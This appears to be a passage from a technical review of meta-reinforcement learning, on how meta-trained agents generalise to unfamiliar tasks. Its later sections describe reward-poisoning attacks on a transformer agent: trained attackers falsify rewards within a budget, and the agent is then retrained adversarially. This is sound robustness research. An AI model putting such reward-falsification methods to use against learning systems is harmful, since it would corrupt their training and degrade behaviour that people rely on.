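$$\left|R_p(\mathrm{TS}_p) - R_p(\mathrm{TS}_q)\right| \le 2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \cdot B$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward, over $H$ pulls, between Thompson sampling with the right prior and with the wrong one. $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of the best and worst arms. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same set of tasks. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances the agent has to act differently because of its prior. The other comes from the reward at stake when it does, which can be the reward for the whole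 episode. For some priors the loss does grow with $H^2$, so the worst-case bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

This bound is useful only for small errors in the prior. An agent can't lose more than $HB$ in an episode, so the bound adds nothing once the distance reaches $1/(2H)$, which is 0.025 for an episode of 20 pulls. If all the test tasks are out of distribution, the agent's prior gives them zero probability, so the distance is 1 and the bound is far above $HB$.

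The theorem covers algorithms whose choices change gradually as the posterior changes. It generally doesn't cover Bayes-optimal agents, because near even odds a tiny change in belief can switch which arm they choose. A simpler argument bounds how much worse they do than the best policy under $p$. Replacing $q$ with $p$ changes any fixed policy's expected regret, the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm, by at most $H \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \cdot B$. The agent's policy is the best one under $q$, so its expected regret under $p$ exceeds that of the best policy by at most twice that amount.

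Even this bound can be uninformative, as the two-task bandit shows. Suppose L and R are equally common in a test with 20 pulls per episode, and the agent's prior is 99 to 1. The distance between the priors is 0.49 and $B$ is 0.8, so the bound is 15.7 points out of a possible 16. On average, the agent loses only about 1 point compared with an agent that has the right prior. An agent certain of L has almost the same distance, 0.50, but loses about 7 points. The most important difference between the two agents is whether new evidence can change their choice, and the distance barely reflects it.

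*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the gap between an agent's score on its training tasks and its score on a different distribution of tasks. The bound has three terms. The first measures the mismatch between the two distributions. The second measures how much the trained weights depend on the sample of training tasks, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The third measures how much information each adapted policy retains about its own task, and it doesn't vanish even with infinitely many training tasks.

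The main advance is that the mismatch can be split into parts:

$$D(P \| Q) \le D(\rho \| \rho') + (H+1)\max_{s,a}\left[D(\mathcal{P} \| \mathcal{P}') + D(r \| r')\right]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The parts compare the starting states $\rho$, the rules $\mathcal{P}$ that determine what follows each action, and the rewards $r$. Dashes mark the test versions. If a shifted task changes only its rewards, the other parts are zero. The total variation distance that Simchowitz and colleagues use measures all these changes together.

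Liu's bound also becomes uninformative once the divergence passes one half, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this analysis and the mismatch term alone then exceeds the largest possible gap in scores. Training on task L and testing on task R already gives a divergence of 1.76 from a single pull of either arm, and the divergence would be infinite if the payouts were certain.

To avoid infinite values, Liu also analyses agents trained on a broad range of tasks and tested on a few of them. In this setting, adding training tasks that have little to do with the test tasks may not help and can even loosen the bound. The theory therefore offers no assurance based on the number of training tasks alone, although a looser bound doesn't mean that the agent gets worse.

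Neither analysis covers an experiment that alters only the observed reward. In both, the reward the agent sees is also the reward it earns.

### Histories that training never produced

In the two-task bandit, any sequence of payouts and misses has some chance of occurring in training, so Bayes' rule always gives a posterior. This changes if the good arm always pays and the bad arm never does. Suppose an agent trained on both tasks pulls arm 1 and gets nothing, then pulls arm 2 and gets nothing. This history is impossible in both L and R, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. An experimenter could create it by setting the observed reward to 0 throughout.

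In their proofs, Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be any distribution after an impossible history. A meta-trained agent's behavior after such a history is similarly unconstrained, because it was never scored during training. Two perfectly trained networks could therefore behave completely differently after one.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on how the network generalises, especially in episodes longer than the training ones. In examples from Mikulik and colleagues, networks trained on 20-step episodes still tracked the optimal agent in 30-step episodes. But the theory doesn't predict when networks will generalise well, and Ortega and colleagues list how to design training tasks that lead to good behaviour out of distribution as an open problem.

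Histories that are possible but extremely rare cause almost the same difficulty. With the original payouts of 0.9 and 0.1 and a million L episodes for every R episode, an optimal agent would switch after seven misses on arm 1. Only about one episode in 1.7 million would open with seven misses on that arm, so the network would get almost no practice at switching. It could finish a long training run without learning to switch and lose almost no reward as a result. An agent that fails to switch may therefore be correctly applying a strong prior, or it may never have learned how to respond to that much contrary evidence. Only measurements on shifted tasks can show how trained networks behave after such histories.

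### Training agents to respond to their own ignorance

A Bayes-optimal agent cannot conclude that it is facing a task it wasn't trained for. It averages over the tasks in its prior as though one of them had to be correct. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) describes this in terms of risk and ambiguity. Risk means that the odds are known, as with a roulette wheel, while ambiguity means that they are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent treats ambiguity as if it were risk.

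An agent could respond to ambiguity by keeping a set $\Delta$ of different priors and judging each action by the worst of them:

$$Q_{\text{amb}}(a) = \min_{p \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\,r \mid a\,\right]$$

This gives the ordinary expected reward when the priors agree and makes the agent cautious when they disagree. As the agent learns more, the priors converge and the agent becomes less cautious.

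Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated this with a group of 20 networks, trained separately on the same tasks from different random starting weights. The networks should agree on familiar tasks, because they all approach the same optimal solution, but they tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones, where training does not push them toward a common answer. The researchers then froze the group and trained a top-level network to choose actions from the mean and spread of the group's value estimates. They did not give this network the raw observation, because it might have learned to recognise particular unfamiliar objects instead of responding to the disagreement.

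In the main experiments, the agent chose between two urns of ten coloured marbles and received a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn marble was green, 0 if it was white and −1 if it was red. The group of networks trained only on these colours, while the top-level network also trained on urns containing blue marbles. The final test offered a choice between an urn with only white marbles and one with some yellow marbles, which were new to every network.

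The spread of the group's estimates grew with the number of yellow marbles. The agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had been worth −1 in training, and preferred those urns if blue marbles had been worth a positive amount. The pattern was similar when the agent couldn't see inside the urns and had to learn about their contents from 20 draws.

It also held in a small grid world where the agent collected marbles, with grey as the new colour. Agents that had encountered bad blue marbles picked up fewer grey ones than agents that had encountered good blue marbles. They also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey made the green ones harder to reach.

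These agents respond to unfamiliarity, which an ordinary meta-trained agent has no particular reason to do, but they learned this response in training. The agent has no information about yellow marbles and avoids them only because other unfamiliar marbles turned out badly. If unfamiliar things had usually been good in training but were dangerous in the test, the same method would make the agent seek them out.

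The method also works only when the networks in the group disagree. If they all generalize in the same wrong way, the top-level network gets no signal of the error. In the two-task bandit, networks trained equally often on L and R would all favor arm 2 after a few pulls of task L with inverted rewards, because those pulls would resemble an ordinary episode of task R.

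## Small agents on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers have tested small meta-trained agents on many tasks that could not have appeared in training, while keeping the reward input accurate. These experiments can show whether an agent carries over habits from its training tasks, and what form those habits take. Because true and observed reward are equal in all of them, the results don't reveal which of the two an agent pursues.

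### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a four-legged robot has trained only on targets to its right and now has to reach one on its left. It could fail in three ways:

- It acts well for the wrong training task. It might walk to some point on the right and stop there, as it would if the target were at that point.
- It stops updating. It walks right at full speed for the whole episode, whatever rewards it receives.
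- It acts incoherently. The unfamiliar rewards put its memory into a state that training never shaped, and it stumbles about in a way that would suit no target.

Behaviour that would suit a training task but not the current one is good evidence of a task prior, because the agent still responds to its rewards but acts as if only the training tasks were possible. An agent that stops updating might have an extreme prior, like the bandit agent trained only on task L, or its network might be unable to process the new inputs. Incoherent behaviour is even weaker evidence of which tasks the agent expects.

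Langosco and colleagues similarly distinguished pursuing a wrong goal from malfunctioning, but their agents had no memory, so the researchers did not have to ask whether an agent had stopped updating.

To tell these failures apart, a reader needs a record of what the agent did. Most papers publish only how much reward it earned.

### Bandits from another family

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five families of two-armed bandits and tested them on all five. In the independent family, each arm's payout probability is a separate uniform draw between 0 and 1. In the other four, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a payout on one arm is evidence against the other. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy family, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium family, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard family. The uniform family allows any pair that adds up to 1. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes of 100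 pulls and then played with fixed weights.

Training on any correlated family hurt performance on independent arms. Agents trained on independent arms did worse on correlated arms than agents trained on correlated arms. Agents mostly transferred well between correlated families, though those trained on hard bandits did relatively poorly on the other families. Agents trained on easy or medium bandits did well on the much wider uniform family, and on hard bandits they matched or slightly beat agents trained on hard bandits.

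Theory explains most of this. As in the two-task bandit, a pull gives the same information whichever arm the agent chooses. The Bayes-optimal rule is therefore to give an arm a point when it pays, give the other arm a point when it misses, and pull whichever arm is ahead. This rule is optimal in all four correlated families because the two arms are symmetric in each. An agent that has learned it from one family should therefore do well on the others, whatever payout probabilities it expects.

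On independent arms, the tally rule produces recognisable errors. If the arms give rewards with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, most pulls go unrewarded, and each of these adds a point to the other arm, so the agent keeps switching. It makes about two thirds of its pulls on the better arm in the long run, and longer episodes don't improve this share. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the agent usually stays with whichever arm it tries first. An agent that showed both patterns would clearly be using a strategy suited to a different family of tasks. But Wang and colleagues report only the regret for these tests, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

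The tally rule also casts doubt on their explanation for the agents trained on hard bandits. They suggest that this training may produce an algorithm more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem is so difficult. But an agent that was optimal on hard bandits would also be optimal on easy ones, so the prior alone can't be the reason. More likely, these agents never learned the rule properly, since a wrong choice lowers the expected reward by only 0.2 per pull and so gives the outer loop a weak training signal. The agents' memories may also have entered unfamiliar states, because after 100 pulls the better arm leads the tally by about 20 points on average in a hard bandit and by about 80 in an easy one.

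All these figures somewhat overstate how well a typical agent would do. Wang and colleagues averaged the five best of 100 training runs, choosing the five separately for each combination of agent and task, so the results show how well such agents can transfer.

### An ant with its target on the wrong side

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to reach targets on its right, then tested it with targets on its left. The RL² agent solved the task extremely quickly when the target was on the right, but when the target was on the left, it still walked right, though more slowly.

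The researchers concluded that RL² had completely overfitted to its training tasks. They took the slower pace as a sign that the agent had detected an unexpected reward, which would mean it had not simply stopped updating. But the slower pace alone doesn't show that the agent was acting well for some target on the right. An ant that had inferred such a target would slow down and stop near it, while an ant in an unfamiliar memory state might keep moving slowly right indefinitely. A plot of the ant's path could distinguish these cases, but the published test curves show only performance.

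MAML, which adjusts its weights at test time, also failed at first. After its usual single update, it walked the wrong way about as fast as it had walked the right way in training. After ten updates, each using 8,192 steps of experience, it overtook RL². The method Houthooft and colleagues proposed did best. Its outer loop learns a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and this function then trains a new network from random weights. Networks trained this way quickly learned to reach targets on the left.

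The ant experiment had a lot of influence for a test on a single task. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Task Embedding and Shared Policy*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) trained four simulated robots on targets inside a circle and tested them on targets in a ring around it. They left RL² out of the comparison, citing the ant experiment as evidence that recurrent meta-learners tend to overfit completely. Including RL² would have been a good way to check whether that result held for other robots.

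### Running faster than in training

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020), Mendonca, Geng and colleagues expected gradient descent to keep improving an agent on any task. The learned adaptation of RL² lacks this guarantee.

They tested this with several shifts. A simulated cheetah trained on target speeds of up to 1.5 or 2.5 metres per second and then had to run at 2.5 to 3. An ant trained on directions in three quarters of a circle and then had to walk in the remaining quarter. In another test, they reversed the controls of three of the cheetah's six joints. The sixth joint, which had always worked normally in training, was always one of the three reversed.

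The reversed joints could clearly reveal a task prior. An agent acting well for the wrong training task would compensate for reversals in three of the first five joints and use the sixth as if it were normal. But Mendonca and colleagues report only total reward, and they compared RL² with other methods only on familiar tasks. On the shifted tasks, they compared their new method with MAML and PEARL, a method that summarises its experience of a task and feeds the summary to the policy. The new method beat both on most of the shifts, and all three did worse the further a task was from training.

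Melo (2022) ran a similar test on RL² itself in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*. The cheetah trained on target speeds between 0 and 3 and was then tested on 20 targets between 3 and 4. Melo's agent, which replaces the recurrent network of RL² with a transformer, did best. Melo suggested that the other methods had memorised aspects of the training tasks.

The scores appear only in a graph, from which Hoppmann and Scholz estimate that RL² scores about −150 almost from the first episode and MAML no better than −400. This is the opposite of what the guarantee for gradient descent would suggest. They think the most likely reason is that RL² adapts quickly, but warn that the published graphs aren't enough to tell whether this is right.

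A rough calculation suggests another explanation. It assumes that a run lasts 200 steps, as in the tests by Mendonca and colleagues, and that the penalty at each step equals the gap between the actual and the target speed. The table compares the scores that Hoppmann and Scholz read from Melo's graphs with those of two imaginary runners that reach their chosen speed immediately and have no penalty for effort.

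| Runner | Average score, targets from 0 to 3 | Average score, targets from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | About −25 | About −150 |
| MAML | About −150 | −400 to −500 |
| Always runs at 1.5 | −150 | −400 |
| Runs at the training speed closest to the target | 0 | −100 |

MAML's scores are close to those of a runner that always chooses the middle of the training range. MAML may hardly have adapted to the target speed even on familiar tasks, in which case beating it is not much of an achievement. RL²'s scores would fit an agent that runs at about the top speed it trained for whenever the target is higher. Such an agent would be acting well for the nearest training task, and would appear to generalise only because that task was so close to the new one. In the ant experiment, by contrast, the nearest training task was in the opposite direction.

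A recording of the cheetah running steadily at 3 wouldn't prove this, because the agent might have worked out that the target was higher but been unable to run faster than any training task required. A brief slowdown would be a better sign. As Melo points out, each reward fits two target speeds. If the cheetah runs at 3 and misses the target by 0.5, the target could be 2.5 or 3.5. Training never included 3.5, so an agent with a strong task prior should slow down to 2.5, where it would find that the gap had grown to 1. No training target fits both measurements, and the theory doesn't predict what the agent would do next.

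### A robot with a different body

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, tested a much larger shift by changing the robot itself, using the cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a lunar lander. Their method, MetaGenRL, like that of Houthooft and colleagues, learns an objective function in its outer loop and then uses it to train new agents from random weights. The function is a recurrent network with about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 for each agent's policy and critic.

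The table gives average scores, and an asterisk marks robots that did not appear in training. PPO is a standard hand-designed RL algorithm that was trained from scratch on each robot.

| Trained on | Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah and hopper | RL² | 5180 | 289 | −479* |
| Cheetah and hopper | MetaGenRL | 2185 | 2439 | 18* |
| Cheetah and lander | RL² | 2218 | 5* | 283 |
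| Cheetah and lander | MetaGenRL | 2552 | 2363* | 258 |
| None | PPO | 1455 | 1894 | 187 |

RL² failed completely on the unfamiliar robots, and its score on the hopper stayed flat throughout the test. Kirsch and colleagues concluded that it had entirely overfitted to the training robots.

This is weak evidence of a task prior. The robots have different numbers of sensors and motors, so the researchers padded the inputs and outputs of the smaller ones with zeros to match the others. An input that described part of the cheetah's body in training could describe a different part of the hopper's, and the same output could move a different joint. An episode on the hopper ends when it falls over, so a score of 5 suggests that it fell almost at once. That looks like incoherent behaviour, although Kirsch and colleagues published no recordings to confirm it. RL² also scored only 289 on the hopper when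 it had trained on it, so part of the problem existed before any shift.

The two methods also had very different opportunities to learn. A new MetaGenRL agent could adjust its weights over a million steps, while the RL² agent had fixed weights and a memory that lasted two episodes. Longer memory didn't improve the RL² results in training. The comparison shows that a learning rule can transfer to a new body when the agent learns by changing its weights, but not what the RL² agent treated the new body as.

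### Failures without a shift

An agent can also fail to adapt when the test tasks come from the same process as the training tasks. *Alchemy* (Jane Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a game in which the agent uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. The rules for what each potion does change from one episode to the next, so a good player experiments early and uses what it learns in later trials. The trained agents barely beat a heuristic that chose potions at random and fell far short of an ideal Bayesian player.

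A wrong task prior is an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because the test episodes came from the same distribution as the training episodes. The agents had mostly failed to learn how to experiment. If researchers had tested them only on a shifted version of the game, the same scores might have looked like evidence of rigid habits. Researchers therefore need to show that an agent adapts on familiar tasks before they can infer anything about its prior from a failure on unfamiliar ones.

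A second difficulty is that an agent may not learn the regularities the experimenter had in mind. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) had people and trained agents play a game in which they tried to uncover red tiles and avoid blue ones on a board of hidden tiles. Simple rules, such as one for drawing a chain, generated the patterns on one set of boards. A second set had similar statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles matched, but no underlying rules. People did better on the boards with rules, while the agents did better on the boards without them.

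The agents had apparently learned the local statistics more readily than the rules. Whether a task counts as out of distribution depends on the process that generated the training set, but a network that learned only the statistics might handle a new rule with the same statistics and fail on a familiar rule with different ones. The task prior in the weights can therefore differ from the training distribution, although the theory of perfectly trained agents treats them as the same.

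### Learning from records of failure

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a transformer trained on recordings of an ordinary RL algorithm learning. In one test, a bandit with ten arms, the good arms were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. The transformer still used its rewards to improve, with its weights fixed.

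The shift was milder than the ant's, because good even-numbered arms were rare in training but not impossible. An optimal agent with an accurate prior would also recover after wasting some pulls on odd arms. But an RL² agent gets less practice at recovering as it improves, because it soon stops making long series of bad choices.

The recordings used in Algorithm Distillation contain many such series because the original algorithm starts out knowing nothing, so the transformer learns what to do after repeated failure during its normal training. This may be why it coped with the shift, although a single bandit test is not enough evidence to establish that. If this explanation is right, better training data could fix some failures without changing which tasks the agent expects.

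### What the remedies suggest about the cause

If a task prior is the problem, training on a wider range of tasks should help, provided that the new tasks resemble the test. But when Kirsch and colleagues trained MetaGenRL on two more robots and twice as many agents, its score on the unfamiliar hopper rose only from 2363 to 2452, and its score on the unfamiliar lander fell from 18 to −148. They suggest that their objective function was too simple to benefit, since it doesn't receive the robot's observations and so can't easily distinguish between robots. Their experiment is weak evidence about RL², which does receive observations. The XLand experiments test broad training on much larger agents with memory.

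Which tasks an agent practises may matter more than how many. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) mapped PEARL's performance on simulated ants with different target velocities. Training sampled the targets uniformly from −3 to 3 in each of two directions, but PEARL still fell furthest short of the best possible score at high speeds. An agent can therefore be weak near the edge of its training range, even on tasks within it.

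Their remedy is to search for the hardest task and train on that:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\left[\,R^{*}(\psi) - R(\phi,\psi)\,\right]$$

Here $\psi$ is the task, $R^{*}(\psi)$ is the best possible score on it, and $R(\phi,\psi)$ is the score the system gets with what it has learned so far, $\phi$. Lin and colleagues report better results in the worst case and on out-of-distribution tasks. But in their system, $\phi$ is a model of how the robot moves, and the researchers give the system the reward function of each new task. The system never has to infer the task from its rewards, so its success can't show what goes wrong when RL² has to infer the task that way.

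Other researchers have built symmetries into the learner. The objective function in MetaGenRL processes every motor with the same weights and averages the results, so it can't learn a rule specific to one motor. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues gave similar symmetries to an agent with memory and fixed weights, so that shuffling its inputs or actions doesn't change how it learns. This improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks and on unfamiliar sets of observations and actions.

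The agent in that result still has fixed weights at test time, so fixed weights can't be the whole reason RL² generalises badly. At least some of its failures seem to come from habits tied to particular inputs and outputs, roughly as the padded robots would lead us to expect. Such habits are a crude kind of task prior. For example, the agent can act as if the third output always moves the knee without any estimate of which goals are likely.

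A third remedy is to give the agent explicit estimates of each action's value, meaning the total reward it should lead to. In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) ran a standard RL algorithm alongside a transformer version of RL². For each new task, the algorithm builds a model from the experience so far and uses it to calculate these values. The agent receives them along with its usual inputs and a count of how often it has tried each action. The standard algorithm starts from scratch on every task, so its estimates become more accurate with experience whether or not the task resembles the training tasks.

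On bandits, the estimates made little difference. The test bandits drew their reward probabilities from a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution. Over 500 pulls, RL² earned an average of 430.2 and RL³ earned 434.9, with standard errors of 2.8. The shift was too mild to cause a serious failure. On randomly generated tasks with ten states and five actions, the agents performed similarly with up to 500 steps. With more steps, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse.

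The gap was larger in mazes of 13 by 13 tiles, where the agent has to find a goal while avoiding obstacles, slippery tiles and deadly tiles. Bhatia and colleagues changed the mazes in five ways, for example by adding obstacles or always putting the goal in a corner, and RL³ did better than RL² each time. When they made movement on most tiles fully predictable, both agents improved, but RL³ gained 80% more points than RL². Its value estimates become accurate faster when the same action always has the same result.

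RL² had access to all the experience that went into these estimates, so its lower scores can't be due to missing information. The evidence suggests a general weakness in drawing useful conclusions from a long history, not just a task prior that led it to misread that experience. RL³ also did better on familiar mazes, and its advantage on the random tasks grew with the length of the episode whether or not the tasks were shifted. Kirsch and colleagues found something similar when they removed value estimates from MetaGenRL's objective function. It then made no meaningful progress, even with a robot from its training set.

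Lan and colleagues provide the best evidence that performance on familiar tasks can hide such differences. Their agent uses a network to summarise its experience of a task, and a penalty in training keeps the summaries for different tasks from getting too far apart. When they removed the penalty, or let the policy itself change for each task, the agent did about as well as before on familiar tasks but much worse on targets outside the training circle. Training scores were therefore almost no help in choosing between versions, even though the agent's design determined how it behaved on unfamiliar tasks.

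A direct test would be to predict an agent's specific mistakes from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this for RL agents in general. It covers more than 100 training set-ups, tests each on over 250 out-of-distribution environments, and presents a method that predicts behaviour fairly well from the set-up. For a meta-trained bandit agent, the prediction could be as simple as the share of pulls on each arm. An agent trained on correlated arms should divide its pulls two to one when the arms have reward rates of 0.3 and 0.1. There would be no reason to expect that split from an agent that had merely broken down.

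## Experiments that alter the reward signal

A reward can give an agent useful information as well as points. Wang and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a bandit task in which the trained agent starts every episode by choosing the arm that gives the smallest reward. The observed rewards were accurate throughout, but the task shows how much an agent can learn from a single reward. An experimenter who falsifies a reward therefore also falsifies whatever the agent would have learned from it.

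### The arm that pays least

The bandit has eleven arms, and their payouts are deterministic within an episode. One of the first ten arms is the target and pays 5, while the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. Each episode lasts five pulls, and the target changes at random between episodes.

On the first pull, the first ten arms give an average reward of 1.4, and the eleventh gives only 0.55. But an agent that pulls the eleventh arm first can then collect 5 on each of the other four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the first ten arms one by one, and stays on the target if it finds it, averages a total of 11.

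The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the target. Thompson sampling searched through the ordinary arms, even with the correct prior, because the eleventh arm is never the best one. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has rarely tried, did even worse because it tries every arm once, even after finding the target.

This rules out simple habits such as repeating whatever action paid well. After a payout of 0.1, the lowest in the game, the agent pulls arm 1 for the rest of the episode. The agent also has to combine the payout with its own last action, because a payout of 1 from arm 3 means that arm 3 is not the target, while the same payout from arm 11 means that arm 10 is.

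Wang and colleagues gave each possible payout its own on/off input to make learning easier. Nothing in the input marked 5 as larger than 0.2, so the network had to learn from training what each signal was worth. Hubinger later suggested passing the reward through a random network, which would create much the same situation.

The experiment can't show whether an agent pursues true reward or observed reward, because starting with the eleventh arm maximises both. Falsifying the clue wouldn't show this either. If the input showed 0.7 when the target was arm 2, an agent pursuing either kind of reward would choose arm 7, and so would an agent following a routine fitted to training. Arm 7 would then give a reward of 1, which never happened after a 0.7 in training, and the theory doesn't predict what the agent would do next.

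### False rewards in a five-armed bandit

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested what happens when many of an agent's observed rewards are false. Their agent is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), here a small network with the design of GPT-2, trained from scratch. To train it, they draw many tasks, record some interactions with each, and get the best action from an oracle, a program that knows the task. The transformer receives the record $D$ and the current state $s$, and training raises the probability it gives to the oracle's action $a^\star$:

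$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid D, s)\right]$$

At test time the record starts empty, and each action and its observed reward go into the record before the next choice.

In the main test, the agent has 500 pulls on a bandit with five arms. Each arm's mean payout is a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and single payouts vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. A second program, the attacker, falsifies some of the rewards before the agent receives them:

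$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} \bar r_t + \phi(a_t) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \\ \bar r_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the true reward, $\tilde r_t$ is the observed reward, and $\phi(a)$ is a fixed amount for each arm. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 10%, 20% or 40% and scored the agent only on true reward. Each task has its own attacker, which uses reinforcement learning to choose amounts that lower the agent's true reward. The attacker incurs a penalty if the square root of the sum of the squared amounts exceeds a budget, normally 3.

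Suppose the best arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the next best gives 0.6. An attacker that subtracts 1 from the best arm's reward on 40% of pulls lowers its observed average to 0.4, so a learner that compares averages will choose the second arm. But 60% of the best arm's observed rewards cluster around 0.8 and the rest around −0.2, so a learner that separates the two clusters could still choose correctly.

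The table gives average regret over 500 pulls when the attacker can alter 40% of rewards. For scale, an agent that always chose the second-best arm would have a regret of about 83, one that chose at random would have about 167, and one that always chose the worst arm would have about 333.

| Learner | Accurate rewards | Random corruption | Corruption trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
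| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB that ignores each arm's extreme readings | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT after further training on false rewards | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The researchers drew a random amount of corruption for each arm and kept it fixed, so it didn't average out over many pulls. An arm with a positive amount looked too good for the whole episode.

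Thompson sampling is a useful comparison because we know how it works. It treats every observed reward as evidence about an arm's average payout, and it lost more true reward to the trained corruption than the DPT did. A large loss under false rewards is therefore not evidence that an agent values the reward number it receives as input.

The DPT's advantage over Thompson sampling depended on the size of the false amounts. With a budget of 1 instead of 3, the DPT lost 31.6 points and Thompson sampling lost 30.1 under the corruption trained against each learner. A task prior would explain why the advantage appears only with the larger budget. Nearly all rewards in the DPT's training fell between −1 and 2, so a reading of −2 is implausible for any arm, while a reading of 0.1 is plausible even from an arm whose true reward is 0.8. But the network might instead respond weakly to numbers outside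 its training range, which would produce the same results.

### Where the transformer did worse

In another kind of bandit, false rewards hurt the DPT much more than they hurt a standard algorithm. Each of the ten arms has two numbers, and the task has two hidden numbers. An arm's mean reward is its first number times the task's first, plus its second times the task's second. Because all ten arms share the hidden numbers, pulling one gives information about every arm.

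With accurate rewards, the DPT lost 3.35 points and LinUCB, a version of UCB for bandits of this kind, lost 3.51. When the attacker trained against each, the DPT lost 71.4 points and LinUCB lost 35.2. Random corruption did little harm to either. The DPT's advantage in the five-armed bandit therefore can't have come from a general resistance to false rewards.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested the DPT in a five-by-five grid with two hidden goals, where it perceives only its own position. Over 200 steps, one goal gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there and the other gives 2. The DPT earned 306.8 points on average with accurate rewards, 266.2 with random corruption, and 143.5 with trained corruption. To score as low as 143.5, it must have spent more than a quarter of its steps at neither goal, and so did worse than an agent that had only mistaken the lesser goal for the better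 one.

The attacker in the grid could change a reward by at most 1, so observed rewards could range from −1 to 3, although the DPT's original training contained no reward above 2. In one example, partway through further training, the attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal. The agent then saw a reward of 3 for the first time and settled in a state with low reward, so the attack lowered the agent's true reward by raising the observed reward at the better goal.

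An agent that pursued higher observed rewards should have stayed with the reward of 3. The DPT had learned which actions go with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and it seems to have had no sensible response to a larger one. The theory allows this kind of failure after a history that never occurred in training. However, this is only one illustrated case, and the agent ignored the same attack after another round of training.

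### Training on false rewards

The last row of the table shows the result of 20 further rounds of training on the five-armed bandits. In each round, the agent plays 200 bandits under attack. Training then adjusts the attackers to do more damage and the transformer to predict the oracle's action from the falsified record. Regret under trained corruption fell to 24.2, even though the researchers tested each agent with attackers from a separate run. With accurate rewards, regret rose slightly, from 11.5 to 13.0.

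In the grid, further training raised the agent's return against the original DPT's attackers from 143.5 to 267.5. With accurate rewards it earned almost the same, 267.4, well below the original DPT's 306.8. The method also worked in a three-dimensional world where the agent sees images and must find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. There, return under the original DPT's attackers rose from 70.2 to 116.8, and return with accurate rewards did not fall.

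The agent did not learn to resist false rewards in general. Under random corruption, further training on the five-armed bandits made no real difference: regret was 37.2 before it and 38.7 after. Sasnauskas and colleagues also built a more flexible attacker, a transformer that could see the agent's history and change its strategy during an episode. Agents trained against the simpler attackers had a regret of 22.8 under that kind of attack and 88.1 under the flexible one. The original DPT's regret under the flexible attacker was 97.9. The margins on 88.1 and 97.9 are both about 20 points, so the further training may not have helped at all against this attacker.

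Training directly against the flexible attacker reduced regret to 37.1. But with accurate rewards, these agents had a regret of 21.3, nearly twice that of the original DPT. An agent that allows for sophisticated falsification needs more evidence before it can rely on accurate rewards.

### An informed prior and a corrected posterior

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest two reasons why the retrained agent beats the standard algorithms under attack. One is an informed prior, meaning that the agent knows which tasks are likely and so isn't misled by readings that no likely task would produce. The other is a corrected posterior, meaning that it infers the task while allowing for the attacker. For a bandit, a corrected posterior would have the form

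$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(M) \prod_t \left[(1-\varepsilon)\, p_M(\tilde r_t \mid a_t) + \varepsilon\, q_M(\tilde r_t \mid a_t)\right]$$

where $p_M$ gives the probability of a reading in task $M$ if it is accurate and $q_M$ gives its probability if the attacker has altered it. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the ordinary posterior, which takes every reading at face value.

The correction can reverse which arm a reading favours. In the earlier example, the attacker subtracts 1 from the best arm's payout on 40% of pulls. Suppose the agent reads −0.2 from an arm that could be either the best arm, with a mean of 0.8, or an inferior arm, with a mean of 0.4, that the attacker leaves alone. Without the correction, the reading favours the inferior arm by 35 to 1. With the correction, it favours the best arm by about 3 to 1, because a best arm under attack often shows −0.2 and an inferior arm rarely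 does.

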